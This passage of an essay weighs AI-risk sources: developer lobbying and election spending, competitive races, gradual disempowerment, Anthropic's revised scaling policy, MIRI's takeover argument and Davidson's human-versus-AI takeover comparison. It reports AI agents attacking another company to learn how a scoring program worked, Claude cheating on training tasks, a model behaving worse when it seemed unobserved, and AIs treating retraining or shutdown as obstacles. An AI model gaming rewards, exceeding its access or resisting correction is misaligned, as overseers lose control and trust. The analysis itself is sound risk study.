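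People who fear AI systems most can cite the same incident, because the agents did things OpenAI had not intended. But that doesn't reduce OpenAI's responsibility, because it built the agents, gave them impossible tasks and missed the warnings.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this story. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI excluded from their review the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its own network and its handling of the whole affair. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself. A company has little reason to invent its own mistakes, but it could leave some out. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It stands by its conclusions but admits that it made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging other companies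 from inviting investigators.

### Lobbying and campaign money

AI developers have quickly increased their spending on lobbying the US government. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Both set records between July and September, when Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. In 2025, neither spent much more than $1 million in any quarter.

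Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. All three also lobby on many subjects unrelated to AI.

Small differences between companies' reported lobbying spending may mean little, because the companies use different accounting methods. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives this as the reason the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at $7.5 million, although the figures in their filings add up to only $5.79 million.

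The totals also do not show what a company asked for, though UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* lists some of the subjects. Anthropic lobbied on export controls, children's online safety and who should pay for the electricity that data centres use. OpenAI lobbied on security tests for advanced models, safety oversight and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. That protection could help companies warn one another about dangerous behaviour, but also help them avoid competing.

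Campaign spending is much larger, and developers' leaders are on both sides. Most of the money has gone through two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which began a few months later to oppose Leading the Future, wants stricter rules. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the November 2026 elections.

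| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers include | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores, a candidate in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

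*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit linked to that network, on condition that none of it went to elections. Such a gift may still help a campaign indirectly if it frees other donors' money for elections.

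Opponents of regulation won their clearest victory in June, when Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary. His supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future, so money alone can't explain the result. But other politicians may have learned that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars of advertising against them.

Leading the Future's high success rate is less impressive than it looks because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future also spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. The group spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race but endorsed state AI rules that its funders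 oppose.

Election figures show that Public First spent more than its opponent. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and told reporters that all the money is on the side of no regulation. The figures also make it hard to treat AI developers as a single lobby, although both networks promote AI and depend largely on technology industry money.

Still, opponents of regulation have an easier task. A new federal law needs the approval of both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature, so a company that wants no law has to block it at only one of these stages. The two networks' totals also don't include everything that people who run AI developers spend on politics. Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, spent more than $445 million on the same elections, nearly four times as much as both networks combined. It is unclear how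 much of that spending had anything to do with AI rules, but a politician who owes his seat to Musk may hesitate to regulate xAI.

OpenAI's employees also constrained one of its leaders. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but backed out after the Bores race because so many employees objected. Their influence depended on the company needing them, as it had when Altman was dismissed.

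### Power without an army

The main counterargument is that companies lack armies, legal authority and legitimacy, which is largely why Amodei ranks them fourth. Forethought accepts much of this. A government has far more force than any company within its borders, can monitor it, and can take control of it if it becomes too powerful. Governments have already used milder powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Pentagon went further by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

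Companies nevertheless have some advantages that states lack. In *The AI Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal compares about $3.3 billion of US government spending on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. The comparison leaves out military research, and spending on data centres does not necessarily give companies power over people. His stronger point is that developers understand their systems better than regulators do, so a government may not know when it needs to act.

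Advanced AI might also give companies some of what they lack. In theory, an army seems the easiest of these to supply. Forethought imagines that a company with superintelligence could build one very quickly, and Segal thinks such a company could launch cyberattacks or develop new weapons. But factories and robots take time to build and are hard to hide, so the government would probably have a chance to intervene. The company would avoid this problem if weapons the government already owned had hidden loyalties to it. A cyberattack might avoid it too, though controlling a country takes more than disabling its computers.

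AI cannot give a company the legal right to arrest people or collect taxes, but a company could get legal authority from someone who already has it, for example by helping a president stay in office illegally in return for a share of power. It would then make little sense to argue about whether to fear the company or the government more.

Legitimacy is harder still for an AI developer to gain. People often obey courts and elected officials because they think they should, but few feel that way about a chief executive. AI might persuade some of them to change their minds, or make their refusal matter less by doing the work they refuse to do. Both would help a dictator in government at least as much, and he would start with people who are already used to obeying the government.

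This reply is strongest for Americans, whose government has power over most of the leading developers. A small country that relies on a foreign company's AI has far less protection. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. The country's army would be of little use because the company's data centres and executives would be abroad.

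Even in the United States, the government would have to notice the danger early, because it can stop a company with a modest lead but perhaps not one that already has superintelligence. It now has a good chance of noticing in time, because a developer needs thousands of employees, huge data centres and chips from other companies, and any of these could reveal the danger. That chance would shrink if AI replaced most of the employees and outsiders could not inspect the systems that a developer kept for its own use.

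## The case for fearing markets and competition most

If competition helped cause the similar security failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, replacing one company's managers may not prevent another failure. People who fear competition most apply this reasoning to the whole AI transition. They think new leaders would face the same rivals and investors as the old ones and soon make the same decisions.

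This could happen even if the new leaders were better people, because competition affects who stays in charge as well as what they decide. A chief executive who refuses to hurry may lose customers to a faster rival, and the owners may then replace her with someone who will hurry.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each choose between being careful and rushing. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything a company gains or loses from its choice, including profit, market share and the cost of accidents. A's payoff comes first.

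| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. A gets one more by rushing either way, so A rushes. B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers may understand this and still rush.

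A binding agreement helps because it changes the payoffs, unlike a promise to be careful, which each developer gains by breaking. If a regulator imposes a fine of 2 units for rushing, the payoff from rushing alone falls from 4 to 2, and the payoff from rushing alongside a rival falls from 1 to −1. Being careful is then better whatever the other developer does. Any fine above 1 is enough if the regulator catches every offender. If it catches only half, the fine must be above 2, so an agreement depends on inspection as well as punishment.

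New managers would face the same table. A manager who personally valued caution at 2 extra units would choose caution, but if the rival rushed, her company would still get 0 and its owners would have a reason to dismiss her.

But the result depends on the numbers, which nobody has measured for AI. Suppose that a developer who rushes alone has so many accidents that it gets only 2. Each developer would then prefer to be careful if it thought the other more likely than not to do the same, so trust and good leadership could solve the problem. Repeating the game can also help. If the original game goes on indefinitely and each developer responds to a rush by rushing in every later round, being careful is the better choice for any developer that values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This fails if the winner of one round gets so far ahead that there is no next round,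 as people who expect an intelligence explosion fear.

### Losing control without a coup

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe that could begin without a sudden attack. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it has no such test for whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and those that aren't, because it can search through a vast number of strategies for achieving the measurable ones.

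Police using such systems might at first reduce reported crime by preventing crime, and later by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. Companies might increase profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while, people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually that job would become too complicated for them, and they would hand it to AI systems that were also pursuing measurable targets.

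Competition matters most when someone tries to stop the AI transition. Christiano expects some states might slow down but would then fall behind economically and militarily. Other states would have little reason to copy them, since people would be getting richer for a time and well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

He offers this as an account of what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems do what their operators intend. It is therefore a case for fearing misalignment as well as competition, since competition explains why people keep using the systems but misalignment explains much of the damage. Carl Shulman objected in a comment that the essay's mild wording hides the role of force. He argued that if people could no longer take back control, it would be because AI systems controlled the weapons.

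Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, put more of the blame on competition itself. He defined a "robust agent-agnostic process" as one that keeps going when someone disturbs a participant and that depends little on who does which job. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, she catches up, and different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

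His main story, the "Production Web", begins with software that advises managers and gradually replaces them. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, and after a few years they can operate without any human-run business. They also sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies and cannot shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

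Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do. In another version, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries have to relax their rules too. People die out in every version because the pressure to produce more remains.

The repetition makes the idea clear but doesn't test it, since Critch wrote all the endings. One reviewer of the post thought he portrayed the economy as too efficient. Large companies can survive for years with outdated methods, and customers may object to automation. Another reviewer argued that the biggest problems still come from AI systems with goals of their own, and said Christiano held a similar view.

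Shareholders need oxygen too, so if each company's AI served them, it should warn them well before the air ran out. One explanation for why it wouldn't is that boards would tell their AI systems to stop asking for approval, because companies that waited would lose business. Over many small decisions, the AI would then move away from what the shareholders wanted. That seems plausible for decisions about contracts and suppliers, but much less so for decisions about drinking water.

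Critch wants both less competitive pressure and AI systems that strongly prefer not to push people aside, so he doesn't treat individual choices as irrelevant. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped him with the concept, suggests looking at monopolies, regulation and unions before considering what a particular company might do. Critch's other example is a "flash war" between two countries that threaten each other with annihilation, which starts because of a fault in one country's warning system. No market is involved, and it makes little difference whether a computer or an officer following instructions orders the retaliation.

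### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains more fully why societies might stop serving the people in them. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. But institutions also treat people fairly well because they depend on people's work and cooperation. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

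Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Consumer spending is around 70% of US economic output. Workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. If AI could do nearly all of people's work more cheaply, most people would lose both their income and their influence over what companies produce.

A company might want to keep people in charge of investment or purchasing, but it would lose business to competitors whose AI decided faster. The shift to AI could also speed itself up, because once students and employers expected AI to take over a profession, they would spend less on training for it, and soon fewer people would be able to do the job.

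States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and run the administration. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives off AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets much of its income from a resource such as oil and can more easily ignore its citizens. In their account, AI removes the same checks as in Amodei's account of repression, but nobody has to want a dictatorship. A ministry may automate to save money, and an army may automate because a rival army has.

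Their argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its believers would die out with them. An idea that AI systems could write down, recommend and pass to one another could spread without people. Their early example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their articles became training data, and models from other companies later took on the same personality with little prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it is far from being a culture that no longer needs people.

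People might hope to use one institution to repair another. For example, if AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living at the same time as it stopped needing them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their say in how society develops. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction and say that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

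The most important point in "Gradual Disempowerment" is that people as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did what its user asked. This makes gradual disempowerment a stronger argument for ranking competition first than Christiano's scenario, which depends on a failure of alignment.

But it also depends on AI replacing nearly all human work and on nothing interrupting the process. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind, which it says assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment might lead to bans, strikes or a recession that cut off investment in AI. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that any country that stopped would fall behind the rest, but a worldwide recession would affect the other countries too.

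The argument may also underrate votes. Pensioners do little paid work and rarely serve in the army, yet politicians compete hard for their support. Norway remains a democracy despite its large oil income. These examples suggest that people who keep their votes could protect themselves for some time after employers stopped needing them. Neither example settles the question, because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil.

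### Anthropic drops a pledge

If competition overrides good intentions, the effect should be clearest at a company that says it puts safety first. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached certain levels of ability. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include that pledge.

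Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change in much the same terms as the two-developer game, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

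Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. These are sensible promises for a company in a prisoner's dilemma, but Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions apply.

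The evidence for competitive pressure is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic changed its policy in response to a predicted situation, in which one company pauses while reckless rivals continue, and it concedes that this "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund also point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent protections.

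Holden Karnofsky, who described the "caution" and "competition" frames in 2021, now works at Anthropic and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says the main reason for it was to correct design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next levels of ability within two years. The old policy would then have required defences against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to build these defences in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Williams and Freund explain that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached the next level.

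Competition still plays a part in this explanation. Karnofsky writes that slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same, but he considers that implausible. He also says he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem. If he means that some developers would rather race than have everyone slow down, then the game above is wrong about them, because it assumes that both prefer 3 each to 1 each. Such developers would not want a voluntary agreement, so a government would have to impose the slowdown.

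Competition has also improved safety at times. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first safety policy. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since 2023. Anthropic also introduced stronger protections in May 2025, mainly against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and found the burden reasonable even though it acted alone. Competitive pressure did not prevent these precautions, but they were much less burdensome than a long pause would be.

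### Pressure or excuse

Others in the industry have said that it is moving too fast. In 2026, staff at AI developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei asked for coordination in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One would expect both from people caught in a race they dislike.

But a developer that wanted to win the race might also ask for coordination. In the game, A does best by rushing while B is careful, so A would like B to slow down whatever A itself intends to do. Accepting inspections and penalties is better evidence of good faith, because a developer that planned to rush would be worse off under them. The staff letter is somewhat more convincing than a chief executive's essay because employees who criticise the pace of their own industry may annoy the people who decide their pay, though signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

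Political spending is another test of whether AI leaders sincerely feel trapped by competition, since anyone who does should want rules that bind all the competitors. Anthropic says in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, and Amodei has given money to the political network that wants stricter regulation. Williams and Freund still think Anthropic's efforts fall short of what its own reasoning calls for. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has backed the network that wants light regulation, which would make it hard for him to blame his company's haste on a lack of rules.

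Williams and Freund believe the collective action problem is real, but they fear that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company may face real pressure and still exaggerate it, and each company that gives in makes it easier for the next to say it has no choice.

### Jobs, monopolies and capitalism

The economic case for fearing markets doesn't depend on human extinction or even AGI. An employer may want to keep its staff but have to replace them once a competitor cuts its costs with AI. Each company saves on wages, but most customers rely on wages for the money they spend, so if companies all do this, they could end up with fewer customers.

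Earlier machines usually took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI may be different because it could also do the new tasks. In their simplified illustration, wages rise at first, as AI makes the remaining workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, a few years of rising wages would not show that workers were safe. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software, which may add to the pressure to automate.

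Another danger is that competition will leave a few companies in control of the market. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that AI developers have large economies of scale, which may concentrate the market even though competition is currently fierce. Training a leading model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little. Suppose, with invented figures, that training costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $10. The average cost per customer is $110 for a company with 10 million customers and $20 for one with 100 million. The larger company can profit at prices that would drive the smaller one out of business.

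The prospect of a monopoly gives AI developers more reason to race, but remedies for one danger can worsen the other. Breaking up a dominant developer would add competitors to the race and make it harder for them to agree on anything. Letting developers agree to slow down would ease the race, but it could also help them fix prices and keep out newcomers. A single government-led project would end the domestic race, but it would put all that power in one place.

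The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that most fears of AI are really fears of capitalism. In a 2017 essay for *BuzzFeed News*, he argued that technology executives are convinced by the story of an AI that destroys everything in pursuit of one goal because their own companies behave in a similar way. On this view, companies that pursue growth without regard for other people already pose the danger that people fear from a superintelligence.

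Chiang is right that the effect of a labour-saving machine depends on who owns it and who gets the savings. His view also fits Kulveit and colleagues' account of the economy well. It explains much less about rivalry between states, since the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons even though only one of them was capitalist. Executives may have imagined a ruthless AI because they run ruthless companies, but that doesn't show whether the fear is justified, because engineers could still build one.

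### What competition prevents

Competition can also protect people from the dangers that others rank first. Hidden loyalties and exclusive access to the best models are less dangerous when several developers compete, and customers who dislike one company's AI can use another's. Someone who fears human takeover most may therefore accept a somewhat more dangerous race to keep several developers in it.

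Competition also punishes bad products, as the reviewer who mentioned customer backlash expected. Critch himself cites research showing that some industries have raced towards higher standards. Competition protects people best when the harm falls on buyers who can recognise it and switch to another seller. It works badly when the harm falls on someone else, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and not at all after a catastrophe that leaves no customers. Companies also compete to sell to militaries and police forces, which may want the features that everyone else should fear.

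Another objection is that blaming a system lets identifiable people off too easily. In *The New Yorker* in 2023, Chiang compared AI to management consultants whom executives hire partly to avoid responsibility for layoffs. Blaming the market can serve the same purpose. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. Karnofsky writes that he pushed for the new version for about a year and takes significant responsibility for it. If he had argued against it, the pledge might have survived, at least for a time.

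Whether competition excuses a decision depends on how much the developer would have lost by making a better one. Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers if it had paused for years, and most people who replaced its present leaders would probably have felt the same pressure. OpenAI would have lost very little by comparison if it had stopped a test after an alert on 27 June. Competition may explain why its staff were in a hurry, but another team under the same pressure could have stopped the test.

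## The case for fearing the AI systems themselves more than any human institution

A better team could have stopped OpenAI's test, but only because people were still able to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, think people would lose that ability if anyone built superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at everything from science to war. In the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "anyone" includes good governments and careful companies.

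### Why the builder might not matter

MIRI's *The Problem* begins by claiming that AI will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best in about a year. MIRI also thinks an intelligence explosion like the one Forethought describes could follow.

MIRI then argues that very capable AI will pursue goals persistently, because nobody can finish a long and difficult project without working around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it, but it keeps playing to win. For an AI with a long-term goal, people who might retrain it or switch it off are obstacles too, so it would have a reason to stop them even without a survival instinct.

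Those who fear AI systems most also claim that the systems will have the wrong goals. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting a huge network of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing in its goals, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that they now satisfy with junk food. Testing might not reveal the mistake, because an AI waiting for a chance to seize power would behave just like a harmless one.

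Finally, MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. MIRI imagines this AI as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people do, and so do about two hundred years of thinking a week. It accepts that experiments and construction would slow the AI down. Even without hating anyone, the AI might kill people to stop them building a rival, or its factories might produce so much heat that the Earth became uninhabitable.

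The claim about wrong goals implies that it is pointless to rank institutions as builders of superintelligence. MIRI thinks neither a dictator nor a democracy could choose a superintelligence's goals with present methods. If they could, it would matter enormously which of them built it first. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest".

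MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, the problem of choosing a good goal for an AI, from inner alignment, the problem of getting the AI to adopt whatever goal is chosen. If only outer alignment were unsolved, a wise builder could still do better than a foolish one. But while inner alignment is unsolved, any builder, wise or foolish, gets an AI with goals they didn't choose.

The more likely alignment is to fail, the less it matters who builds superintelligence. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bad builder with an obedient superintelligence would have a 50% chance of creating a tyranny, and a good builder 10%. If alignment has a 90% chance of failing, the total chance of disaster is 95% with the bad builder and 91% with the good one. If it has only a 10% chance of failing, the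 totals are 55% and 19%. The choice of builder changes the risk by 36 percentage points when alignment is likely to succeed but by only 4 when it is likely to fail, and a good builder who hurried to win might easily cancel out that 4-point advantage through carelessness.

MIRI still cares about institutions because some of them could stop superintelligence from being built. It wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with advanced AI work confined to a limited number of monitored sites. No company could impose that, so people who accept MIRI's argument depend on governments, including several that Amodei fears. They would also be asking for something close to the global authority that Thiel fears most.

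### Can anyone choose an AI's goals?

Amodei agrees that a data centre full of powerful AI would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, but he doesn't think anyone can show from first principles that it probably would. In his view, the pessimists assume that an AI will have one narrow goal and pursue it by whatever means work best. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up many humanlike characters from the writing they learn from, and that later training seems to select among them.

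Developers have some hope of teaching an AI good character, but it might also acquire a bad one. Amodei imagines models that become paranoid or violent, or that decide humanity deserves extermination for eating animals. He therefore considers misalignment a real danger but not a certainty.

Anthropic saw a small version of this when it told its model Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, then began to act like a bad person in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them find faults in the training. One change of wording was enough, which is some reason for optimism, but the researchers found it only after seeing the bad behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that would kill everyone if the first remedy failed.

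Another of Anthropic's experiments supports MIRI's view more directly. Researchers altered a test model internally to make it operate as if nobody was evaluating it, and it behaved worse. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, although the bad behaviour in this experiment was far less serious than trying to kill people.

Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider alignment impossible. They think people could solve it with enough attempts but may get only one. If so, a great deal depends on whether weaker systems fail first in similar ways, and whether people survive and learn from those failures. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: what happens before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would actually win. MIRI answers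 that people can learn only a limited amount from weaker systems, since none has had a real opportunity to take over.

That is a good reason not to assume that well-meaning builders will get well-meaning AI, but it doesn't justify a figure of 90%, which requires every step to be very likely. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 98%.

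### Would a human ruler be better?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the view in the title, though he calls the piece a rough note and says he is not confident in it. Most people assume that a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover.

He starts by comparing average values. Today's AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He thinks this is because evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, while developers can watch an AI constantly during training and mostly reward it for kindness.

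But neither an average AI nor an average person would seize power. Davidson uses a graph to show why this matters, and an example with invented numbers shows the same thing. In the example, each person and AI has a score for their values, the scores follow bell curves, and only those who score below 30 would seize power.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Average score of those below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
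| AI systems | 60 | 30 | 14 |
| People | 50 | 10 | 26 |

Although the average AI scores better than the average person here, an AI that seizes power scores worse than a person who does. This is because nobody knows much about what future AI systems will value, so their possible scores vary much more.

Davidson then partly withdraws the graph. He argues that willingness to seize power depends less on how good someone's aims are than on how far they respect laws and other people's freedom. An AI that took over would clearly have failed to learn restraint but might still have fairly decent aims, whereas a person who took over would probably be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. He also expects an AI to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human ruler, though he admits the ruler could take an AI's advice.

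His best argument is about cruelty. An AI with strange goals might kill everyone, but it would have no obvious reason to torture anyone, whereas human rulers have tortured people out of sadism and revenge. He concedes that a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less reason to mistreat people than past dictators had.

Davidson's note, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, drew a long discussion. One commenter objected that hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. The commenter argued that most of what people want beyond food and safety involves other people, even if a dictator only wants them to cower, and that things may still improve while people are alive. Another replied that a dictator might find AI companions more satisfying and replace everyone else. Some commenters also argued that a human ruler needs helpers,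 sleeps and eventually dies. These limits apply today, but a ruler with powerful AI might escape all of them.

The more serious objection, raised by several commenters, is that developers will rely less on human approval and more on automated rewards for finishing tasks, which could give AI systems aims that nobody intended. Davidson raises the same objection to his own view, worrying that such systems might value productivity and tidy code and use the future for something almost worthless to people. In a small example of this, OpenAI's agents attacked another company to learn how a scoring program worked.

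Another commenter argued that a capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns the reward. Davidson's wording shows the difficulty. Developers reward AI systems for "being nice" in the LessWrong version, but for "appearing nice" in the version on Forethought's website, updated in May 2025.

The dangers of AI takeover and human takeover both depend on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, an AI takeover is unlikely and would probably not be too terrible, while a would-be dictator can get an AI that obeys him. If it is hard, an AI takeover is more likely and the AI's aims are probably worse. Davidson's conclusion is therefore most convincing when an AI takeover is least likely.

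### Who guides the future

Davidson's comparison would be less useful if an AI takeover almost always meant extinction. In an online discussion in 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that it usually wouldn't, and that AI safety is therefore about who guides the future rather than whether there is one. He expects AI to spread to the stars in essentially every case where it disempowers humanity. He thinks another species capable of technology would probably evolve on Earth even if a pandemic killed everyone.

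He put the chance that some event before 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at less than 1%. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation at more than 50%. If those figures are right, it makes sense to worry mostly about who ends up in control. But his first figure counts a galaxy full of AI, with no people in it, as life having spread to the stars. Someone who cares most about people alive today, or about their grandchildren, has no reason to count it that way.

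If AI disempowers humanity, MacAskill thinks there is a better than even chance, and perhaps 80% or more, that the species will survive beyond 2100. His main reason is that keeping people alive would take few resources. He estimates that all of present civilisation needs about one part in ten trillion of what the solar system contains. A few AI systems that cared slightly about people could easily provide that, whether out of something like nostalgia, to keep a promise made in return for help, or to study human beings.

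Others in the discussion disagreed. One thought there were compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result. Another thought a death rate of around 35% was implausible and expected it to be either below 5% or above 95%.

The survival of the species is also a very low standard, since a few thousand people on a reserve would meet it even if eight billion others had died. MacAskill thinks people would feel fairly content in most of these scenarios, but his argument about resources shows only that AI would have enough to keep everyone alive, not that it would do so. Sparing people could also create other problems for the AI. If MIRI is right about the heat from AI-run factories, the AI would have to slow those factories down or move them off the Earth. The survivors might also try to build a rival AI. A slight fondness for people might not outweigh these problems, though an AI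 that had already won could probably guard a small population without much trouble.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a milder possibility, in which people live well and make their own decisions, but only with the resources a superintelligence allows them. Some people would find that acceptable, while others would regard it as the loss of everything AI safety was supposed to protect.

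One participant asked MacAskill whether AI safety was more about empowering the right people than about aligning the technology. MIRI holds that choosing the right people achieves nothing until somebody can align a superintelligence. But if Davidson is right that alignment will largely succeed, choosing the right people may be harder than alignment.

### Terrorists and lone attackers

Small groups are very unlikely to end up guiding the future, but they could kill a great many people. Amodei worries about them less than about governments and companies, probably much less. Someone who ranks engineered pandemics first can still use much of his evidence.

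Today, the people able to make a biological weapon are mostly well-trained scientists with careers to lose, and few of them want to commit mass murder. People who do want to usually lack the skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but failed to use either as a weapon. Amodei fears that AI could guide an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months. Anthropic's own measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Screening of DNA orders is also weak. In an MIT study, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

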